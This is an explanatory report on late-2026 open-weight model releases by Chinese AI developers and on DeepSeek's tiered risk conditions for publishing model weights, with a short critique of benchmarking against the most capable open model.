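By the end of 2026 some of the leading open-weight developers were holding back their best models, but Moonshot AI published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) called it the largest open model in the world. Alibaba had published a flagship of its Max series for the first time in August, but *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that it kept the next one closed in November. In December Qwen, Alibaba's AI laboratory, released a much smaller Qwen4 model under a permissive licence. MiniMax promised to publish M4's weights, but according to *MiniMax M4 출시* (2026), neither the weights nor a licence had appeared by 4 December.

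DeepSeek still says it is committed to open weights, but on 3 December it published conditions for releasing them. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that the company will compare each new model with existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, the model falls into one of three tiers:

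- If it is weaker than the best open-weight model, DeepSeek may publish it under its standard procedures.
- If it matches or beats the best open-weight model but not the leading closed ones, DeepSeek must analyse and reduce the risks, test it without filters and get approval from an internal ethics committee.
- If it matches the leading closed models, DeepSeek may publish it only with documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below its "red lines", the level of risk it won't accept.

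Comparing a new model with those people can already download makes sense, because releasing a weaker one adds little danger. But it lets the least cautious developer set the standard for the others. If Moonshot AI published a model that was better at hacking, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would no longer need the committee's approval for its hacking ability, even if it had needed it the day before. The red lines don't shift with other developers' releases, but ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis. The committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and it invites outside experts when it thinks it needs them.
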